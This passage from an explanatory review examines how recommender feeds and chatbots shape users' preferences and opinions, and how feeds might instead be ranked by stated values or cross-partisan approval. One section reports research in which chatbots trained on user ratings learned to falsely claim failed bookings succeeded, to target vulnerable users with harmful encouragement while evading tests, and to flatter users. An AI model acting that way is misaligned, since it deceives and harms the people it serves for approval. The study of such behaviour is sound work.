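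The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such a strategy without being programmed to look for it. But the researchers designed the simulated users to become more partisan when they read an opponent's article, and real people do not reliably react that way. The gain from steering was also small, since a crude rule that recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm repeatedly settled on the harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The small gain also means that a platform might be able to forbid steering without losing much engagement.

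In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to restrict how recommender systems shift users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender system. Engineers could then spot a harmful shift before launching the system.

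To judge the shifts, the researchers scored each item a user chose according to three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones the user started with, and the "natural" ones the user would have developed if recommendations had been random. A system that has changed its users a lot will do well on the first score and badly on the other two. The researchers trained the penalised version in the table to maximise all three.

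| Type of system | Current preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system won the most engagement, but its users chose items that would have been worthless to them by their original tastes. The one-step system also shifted users' tastes, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift but left engagement 30% below the long-horizon system's, although the paper calls this loss slight.

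These users were simulated too, and the researchers deliberately designed the environment to reward steering. The "natural" baseline is also debatable, since random recommendations shape people's tastes as well. People given random posts in Kalra's Indian experiment used the platform much less, which suggests that few of them found such a feed natural. The penalty would also discourage a system from introducing someone to a new interest, such as jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and present it as a cautious first step.

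### How far ahead do real systems look?

Long-horizon learning is less common on real platforms than the simulations might suggest. In 2025, engineers at Pinterest wrote that its use in very large recommender systems "remains scarce", because such systems choose from hundreds of millions of items and are costly to rebuild (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, *RecoMind*). Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that some well-known deployments, such as OneRec, use reinforcement learning only to match the choices of an existing ranking model, not to optimise long-term reward.

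There are exceptions. Ben Ayed and colleagues tested a system that looked ahead to the rest of a session on a live video platform, and the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The Chinese video company Kuaishou looked further ahead, building a system that estimates the long-term value of the relationship between a user and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a live test on 20% of users of its short-video feed raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper describes even a 0.02% gain in retention as highly significant on a platform of that size. A company that values such small gains is unlikely to give up 30% of its engagement voluntarily to avoid changing its users.

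Return visits are hard to optimise directly, so Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for behaviour within a Pinterest session that predicts whether people will return. Among people who had been active at most one day a week, they looked for what distinguished the 4% who soon became active at least three days a week.

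Saving images and following a long chain from one image to the next, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", predicted the change. After the engineers allowed for how much people saw, skimming many subjects did not predict it. Pinterest now rewards the deeper kinds of behaviour on its home feed, in search and in notifications. This might serve users well, since someone who saves twelve kitchen designs is probably planning a kitchen. But the evidence linking longer sessions to quicker returns is correlational, and the same reward could favour material that is hard to stop looking at.

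In all these tests, the systems could have raised engagement by finding what people already liked or by changing their tastes. Watch time and retention do not show which happened. A company could apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition by training a second model that treats users' preferences as fixed and comparing its recommendations with those of the live system.

### Do feeds change people's opinions?

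Even a one-step system could change people's opinions by showing them one kind of post more than another, despite having no incentive to change them. Researchers can test whether a system has this effect without knowing how it was trained.

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

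Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for video in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, using real videos and recommendations, and randomly gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted suggestions. People still chose what to watch. Even heavily slanted suggestions had little effect on their policy views. The exposure was brief, though, so the experiments cannot rule out a slow change over months of viewing.

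Gauthier and colleagues found an effect by testing the change in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

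| Change in percentage points | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Calling criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

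Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off in the other group barely changed the index. That group was about three times as large, so a lack of participants does not explain the difference. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

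The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It promoted conservative activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow them, so those accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds. Among participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, seven weeks with the algorithm increased conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they added while using it.

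This could also explain the Meta result. Its participants were already using ranked feeds, so the experiment measured only the effect of switching ranking off. If years of ranking had influenced whom they followed and what they thought, three months of a chronological feed might not reverse that influence. The X experiment does not prove that this happened on Facebook, where the algorithm, content and owner were all different.

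The asymmetry might also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who choose an algorithmic one. On X, chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more likely to read serious news there. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured difference, such as a stronger wish for control, might still contribute. The study also relied on people's own reports of their opinions and, in most cases, of whether they had kept to the assigned feed.

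The experiment found that X's algorithm moved users towards more conservative positions, but the direction of the effect may differ elsewhere. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) called the experiment rigorous but warned against assuming the same result in other countries, where different political voices may attract the most engagement.

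### Was the influence on X manipulation?

Influence alone does not satisfy the four tests. X had an incentive to increase engagement, and switching the algorithm on did increase it. X would have an incentive to change opinions only if users with more conservative views engaged more, which the experiment did not test. An incentive to change whom people follow is easier to establish. The formula X published in August 2026 awards four points for a predicted follow, so it directly rewards the action that seems to have made the political effect last. However, the experiment took place under an earlier formula.

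There is little evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that such changes in attitude may be "a by-product of the attention economy". On this view, the algorithm promoted engaging posts, many of which happened to be conservative. It would have promoted the same posts even if they had persuaded nobody, so it would not meet the test for steering.

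A looser standard of intent gives a different answer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could also come from a system's designers, the purpose of the product or foreseeable effects. Elon Musk's endorsement of Trump a year after the experiment does not show what engineers told the algorithm to do. Foreseeability is a bigger problem for X, because once researchers have published evidence that a feed changes people's opinions, the company can no longer say it had no reason to expect this.

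The influence was partly covert. X labelled the two feeds, let people choose between them and showed who had written each post, but users could not see that the algorithm was promoting activists and demoting news organisations. A user might reasonably have concluded that activists were simply posting more that summer.

Harm is the most contested test, because becoming more conservative is not an injury. Participants' wellbeing did not change significantly either. The stronger complaint is about autonomy, because people's views changed partly due to a selection they had not chosen and could not inspect. It would be equally strong if the algorithm had moved people to the left. Asking participants afterwards whether they were glad of the change, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, would have helped show whether they had lost anything by their own standards.

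The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a feed influenced its users' opinions, but much weaker evidence that it manipulated those users. Most of the evidence that feeds in general manipulate users still comes from simulations.

### Assistants that learn from approval

A feed can only select from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a different answer for every user. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, the training rewards whatever answers earn their approval.

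Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how badly training a chatbot on user feedback could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more of the kinds of answers users had liked and fewer of the kinds they had disliked.

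In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

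Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background, encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else sensible answers. Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of conversations are affected, a tester who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of missing them all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish this chatbot from the original.

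Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from that data often helped, but in the booking task it led to subtler manipulation. The chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

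The chatbot learned all this with a planning horizon of only one or two replies. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps did not make it significantly more harmful, though Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result. A short horizon is therefore an unreliable safeguard when the reward is a person's opinion of the system, because the system can raise its reward immediately by misleading that person.

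The four tests are easier to apply here than to X. The incentive came directly from the ratings, the users could not see the failed booking, and encouraging someone to take drugs is plainly harmful. To look for intent, the researchers let the chatbot write private reasoning before answering. This reasoning sometimes described deceiving users for their own good, but it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The main weakness is that the study used only simulated users, some of which the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour.

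Some evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

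In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects real people. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on ratings or return visits would have judged the flattering assistant to be better.

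*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which assistants with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice. Because the assistants had these incentives from the start, the experiments show that covert steering can work but not how often training on approval produces it. As a remedy, the paper explores an interface that points out manipulative tactics to users during the conversation.

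## Can a feed be ranked by what people say they value?

A platform that wants to rank a feed by what people say they value cannot ask each user about thousands of candidate posts before showing the first one. Milli and colleagues could build their stated-preference feed because participants had rated every tweet in it. Training on ratings also carries a risk, since it taught some chatbots to flatter their users.

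### From a few answers to a score for every post

Platforms get round this by predicting the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes this for short videos on Facebook. Each day, the company asks users in some randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small model to predict them. The model can estimate an answer for any user and any video, and Facebook moves the video up or down accordingly.

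The small model takes many of its inputs from the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do, so it doesn't replace engagement data. To a large extent, it learns which patterns of engagement go with a good answer.

When Meta's earlier rule classed a video as matching a user's interests, it was correct 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar system that raised satisfaction and watch time in a test on 5.1% of a video app's main traffic.

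These results weaken the idea that a platform must choose between satisfying its users and keeping them. But people can be interested in things they don't value. Someone with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that a diet video matches their interests a great deal.

### What the platforms agreed on

Companies rarely publish such tests, so Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) brought together 18 people from industry and research, with seven large platforms represented, for a day of private discussion. They published the points the group agreed on, with whatever public evidence they could find, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

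The group agreed that ranking by predicted engagement improves retention, meaning more people keep coming back. Twitter, for example, had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But the group also thought platforms could improve retention further by adding quality measures, such as scores for clickbait or informativeness that are the same for every user. Two company experiments show why a platform might miss this improvement.

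| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' ranking | Activity was higher after one month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen after three months |

Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks. Results from a test that short would have favoured dropping Facebook's quality measures and keeping the trashy videos on YouTube. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a gain in two years. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends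 that platforms continuously run experiments lasting at least 12 months and publish the results.

Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If both followed bell curves, the model would pick the one a user rated higher of two posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That small advantage can still be useful over billions of choices, but it is a poor basis for claiming to know what any one person wants.

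The wording of the question also matters. Several participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". More worryingly, a company can test wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. The demotions may have been sensible, but if the employees are right, Facebook was using the survey to present its own judgement as that of its users.

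### Choosing the question that brings people back

In 2024 the group knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since provided some in *Retentive Relevance* (2025). They asked each surveyed user of a large video feed one of three questions, collecting about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries. They then tested whether a person's answer helped predict if that person would come back the next day.

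| Information added to the user's recorded behaviour | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How well it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

The team trained a model to predict answers to the last question and used its estimate, p, to adjust each video's score:

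- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With β at 0.5, a video with a p of 0.18 loses 0.1. In a 14-day test, this rule raised sessions per user by only 0.03%. One likely reason is that the gain in the table came from people's real answers, while the live system had to predict them. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%, so users seem to have seen fewer videos they disliked.

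Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a way to align feeds with people's long-term interests. But they favoured the question about returning because it predicted whether people would return. The question closest to reflective preference, whether the video was worth the user's time, added nothing. People can correctly predict that they will come back for something they wish they could stop watching, so a survey can be one more way to forecast engagement.

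### Controls that few people use

A platform could instead let users set their own preferences. The usual objection is that hardly anyone does. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button. Defaults have far more influence. When Meta tested hiding like counts, 0.72% of people chose to hide them, but 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default.

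A control can still help people who never use it, because the system learns from those who do. Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of each post to predict which posts other people would dislike. Ranking with those predictions raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Controls also provide information that likes don't, since Meta found that people sometimes like a Facebook post and then ask to see less of the same. But organised groups can use negative feedback to bury their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit its weight.

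Instagram has made the most visible recent attempt to get more people to use controls. Its "Your Algorithm" feature lists topics that Meta's AI has inferred from a user's recent activity, and the user can delete topics, add new ones or name things to see less of (Engadget, *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). According to Social Media Today, Instagram first tested it on short videos in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and then announced it for the main feed. Users can ask for more posts about skiing, but not for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). In June 2026, Instagram was testing new ways to reach the feature, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, wrote that the tests left some of users' biggest requests unmet.

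The controls also leave the engagement objective in place. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* says that the Explore page still orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, for example by liking or saving them.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The company has an interest in that conclusion. In the 2020 election experiment, a chronological feed cut time on Instagram by only about 10%, though time and engagement are different measures. Even if Mosseri is right, the figures show only that one alternative is unpopular. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false choice.

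Better design might get more people to state their preferences. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks for preferences while people are watching. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to show fewer. It then imitates a user with those preferences so that YouTube's own system adapts. It also inserts and removes videos itself. For ten days, eight people used this version and seven used one in which they had to open a separate page to state their preferences.

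The first group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the second group made only one refinement in total. One person forgot that the extension existed. Videos people had asked for made up 49.3% of the first group's feeds and 20.3% of the second's. With only 15 participants from a university, the exact figures mean little, but the difference in use is large enough to take seriously.

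Interviewing people may also work better than having them fill in forms. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* found that people preferred feeds based on an interview. Participants could also specify a feed by hand, but they rated posts from those feeds no better than posts from the baseline feed.

### A library of 78 values

Most people who used Compass asked for topics, such as restaurants in New York or the history of the Beatles. A topic control cannot separate a patient explanation of immigration law from an insult to immigrants. Some researchers have therefore tried to rank posts by the values they express.

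Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, started with 145 values from six published frameworks. Three were general theories from psychology and the social sciences, and three concerned social media or recommender systems. The researchers dropped values that nobody could identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared together. This left 78, from "wisdom" and "equality" to "adding humor".

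Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's "For You" feed on X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value the user has chosen: 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the extension sorts the posts by

score = sum of (user's weight × strength of each value in the post)

This is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, except that the user sets the weights.

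To check the labels, the researchers chose 30 posts for each of 12 values and had five people rate every post. The model's labels matched the human ratings on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% for individual values. The model's ratings were also closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were, so part of the error reflects disagreement among people about what posts mean.

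Mistakes still add up, because people with the full library used nearly half of it, about 38 values. If the 81.2% accuracy holds for all of them, the model would misjudge the presence of about seven values per post on average. Some errors will cancel out in the total, but a user who asks why a particular post came first may get a wrong explanation.

In the first user study, 12 people tried one of the six frameworks and then the full library, and 10 preferred the library. In the second, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting their own feeds, 44 of them with the full library of 78 values and the rest with a single framework. Those with the full library most often raised "knowledge, informativeness" and most often lowered "spam, reposts, bots" and "collectivism".

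Kolluri and colleagues argue that the longer list lets people be more precise. For example, the average weight on "equality" was 0.50 for people with a single framework and 0.07 for people with the library, who could also choose "tolerance" or "broadminded". Their explanation is plausible, but people may instead pay less attention to each item on a long list. Better evidence comes from people with a single framework who said a value was missing. In 55 of 84 such answers, the library contained the missing value.

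### Weighting 19 values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used the 19 Schwartz values instead. The list is shorter, and Schwartz's theory also describes which values conflict. This matters because raising one kind of post pushes another down. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value. Users weight each value with a slider from −1 to 1, and a post's score is again the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the matching weight. Tied posts stay in X's original order.

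Suppose a user raises "independent thoughts" to 1, lowers "pleasure" to −0.5 and leaves the other 17 sliders at zero. Four posts with invented ratings would score as follows.

| Post | Independent thoughts | Pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A historian explains why she changed her mind | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A comedian mocks a fashionable opinion | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A railway announces a delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
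| Friends film a beach party | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The order matches what the user asked for, but the score doesn't measure whether a post is true or well argued. A conspiracy theorist who tells followers to trust nobody but themselves could score a 6 for independent thoughts and rank above the historian. A rating of 0 is also ambiguous, because the model gives it both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that oppose it. If a user raises "tolerance", a bigoted post and a football result both get a 0.

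### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments with American X users, using posts from each person's own "For You" feed. In the first, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which contained more of that value. Each person did this for four different values.

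In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. They then tried four times to pick out the feed that followed their settings. The last column below gives the share of feeds people would have had to recognise to get these results if they guessed at random the rest of the time.

| Ranking | Correct choices | Share truly recognised |
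|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider moved | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one slider moved | 61.5% | 23% |

People identified feeds ranked by "caring" 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance with "respect", which here means avoiding upsetting others. Combining values made recognition much harder, although combining many was not clearly worse than combining two or three. The researchers think people struggle to keep several values in mind at once. The ranking formula may also contribute, since a post that expresses five chosen values faintly can rank above one that expresses a single value strongly.

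The team also compared X's original order of posts with the order in 188 feeds made by people who could use all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical lists score 1 and reversed lists score −1. The average was 0.06, which means the lists agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from two random orders.

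Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. The near-zero tau shows that the sliders thoroughly changed the order of the posts, but it does not by itself establish that conclusion, because sorting the posts alphabetically would probably give a similar tau. X had also chosen every post in the pool, so the comparison does not cover posts that its system had already left out.

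### Whose values, and to what end?

People's slider settings mostly resembled their own values, with an average correlation of 0.39, so these feeds could become the "value echo chambers" that Epstein feared. Kolluri and colleagues point out that values are linked to politics, so a person could filter out the other political side without naming it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from the population norm, which would help but would require somebody to choose the limit.

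The language model's labels may also be biased. Earlier research found that popular models tend to reflect Western values. A post about leaving home at 18 might express independence to one reader and disrespect for family to another, and researchers cannot easily measure the bias because there is no correct answer to check against. On average, GPT-4o's labels were closer to the human consensus than an individual person's were, but a consensus can share the model's bias. All the participants in both slider experiments also lived in the United States.

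The formula also works no matter who sets the weights. A government could order platforms to set "lawfulness" and "tradition" to 1 for everyone, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the danger of platforms or governments forcing values on people. Keeping the present system does not avoid the problem, since, as Iyer told Hendrix, "Not making a choice is still a choice." Weights that users can see and change are easier to defend than weights set by a company or government, though most people will keep the default.

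None of these studies tested whether value-based ranking makes people better off. Participants used the slider feeds for one session and the Alexandria feeds for minutes, and their ability to recognise a feed does not show that they were glad of it. Past experience suggests that any benefit to wellbeing would be small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in wellbeing between people with the new ranking and people without it.

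Kolluri and colleagues also leave open whether users would go back to engagement ranking, as defenders of revealed preference would expect. A nurse who raises "caring" to 1 might get a feed full of fundraising appeals, recognise it as what she asked for, and still return to engagement ranking within a week.

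## Can a feed reward agreement across divides without losing its users?

A feed ranked by one person's values may leave out everyone who votes differently. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that win approval from both sides. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) sets out the theory and defines the goal as more understanding and trust across divides, so that people can cooperate or at least argue productively.

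A practical signal for bridging divides is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people on different sides. If one group makes up 80% of users, and 90% of that group but nobody else likes a post, the post has majority approval but not diverse approval. People can also approve of a post without agreeing with its author. A conservative might value a liberal's fair account of a strike and still side with the employer. Bridging doesn't require filling feeds with posts from the other side, which can make hostility worse.

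Giving bridging more weight in a feed's ranking means giving engagement less, and Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how much a platform would lose as a result. They think bridging might benefit the platform through better retention and cheaper moderation, but expect it to be hardest to sustain where platforms compete fiercely for attention.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known use of bridging chooses corrections and doesn't rank a feed. In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. An early version, then called Birdwatch, required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it, which predicts every rating:

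predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general mean, or how readily raters call notes helpful overall.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms are accounted for.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The system finds the viewpoints that best explain past ratings, without using labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, if the two sides rate a note differently, the model attributes the difference to the viewpoint term. Support from both sides raises i_n, the score X uses to decide whether to show the note.

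Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient, with an i_u of 0. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of 1 and right-wing raters −1. The model then fits the left's average rating as 0.2 + i_n + f_n and the right's as 0.2 + i_n − f_n. Solving for the note's helpfulness gives

i_n = (left average + right average)/2 − 0.2

| | Note A | Note B |
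|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 95 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All helpful ratings | 97 of 120 (81%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Viewpoint (f_n) | 0.425 | 0 |
| Helpfulness (i_n) | 0.325 | 0.55 |

According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Note B qualifies but Note A does not, even though A has more than three times as many supporters. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a helpfulness score of −0.08 or lower marks a note as unhelpful. Notes that score between these two thresholds wait for more ratings.

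Unlike this example, the real model pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness. Note B's score would fall to 0.45, which still passes. With 20 equally favourable ratings instead of 40, its score would be 0.38, and it would not yet pass.

### Most notes never appear

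Most notes are left waiting. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, has reported publishing only 6%. Laprevotte refitted the model to X's public data and looked at 529,847 waiting notes that had passed every other check. About a third would reach the threshold if further ratings were as favourable as the existing ones, but 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings after their first day.

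Delay greatly reduces a note's effect. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%, but typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If resharing follows the same timetable, a note prevents only about 9–12% of a post's total resharing.

Community Notes on X are often missing where they matter most. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that the posts that were hardest to fact-check got a note 5.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the easiest.

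Writing more notes won't fix this by itself, because people still have to rate them, even when bots write them. Eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, according to a report listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six bots that dominate the programme.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters chosen to represent the population found these notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. For notes that both systems published, though, the new rule was typically only 0.9 hours faster.

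### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

A note affects one post at a time. To find out whether ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, researchers have to alter whole feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025).

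The 1,256 people who completed the study used X for ten days with a browser extension. For the first three days their feeds were unchanged, and for the next seven the extension reordered the treatment groups' feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what people saw. In one experiment the extension moved these posts far down the feed, and in a parallel experiment it added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

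| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, in degrees | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Change in anger while using X, in points out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The feeling thermometer measures warmth from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Both shifts are small and both intervals nearly reach zero, but the shifts are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostile feelings. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey.

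Removing nearly all the hostile posts had about the same effect as increasing their number by a quarter. The effect may not be proportional to the number of posts, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show that it is.

Engagement showed no statistically significant change. When the extension moved hostile posts down, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. However, a study of this size can't rule out losses that would matter to a platform. The extension also demoted hostile posts without promoting posts that both sides approved of, so the trial supports only part of the case for bridging.

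### Five rules on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a much longer test. They held a competition for new ranking rules, chose three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rules to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

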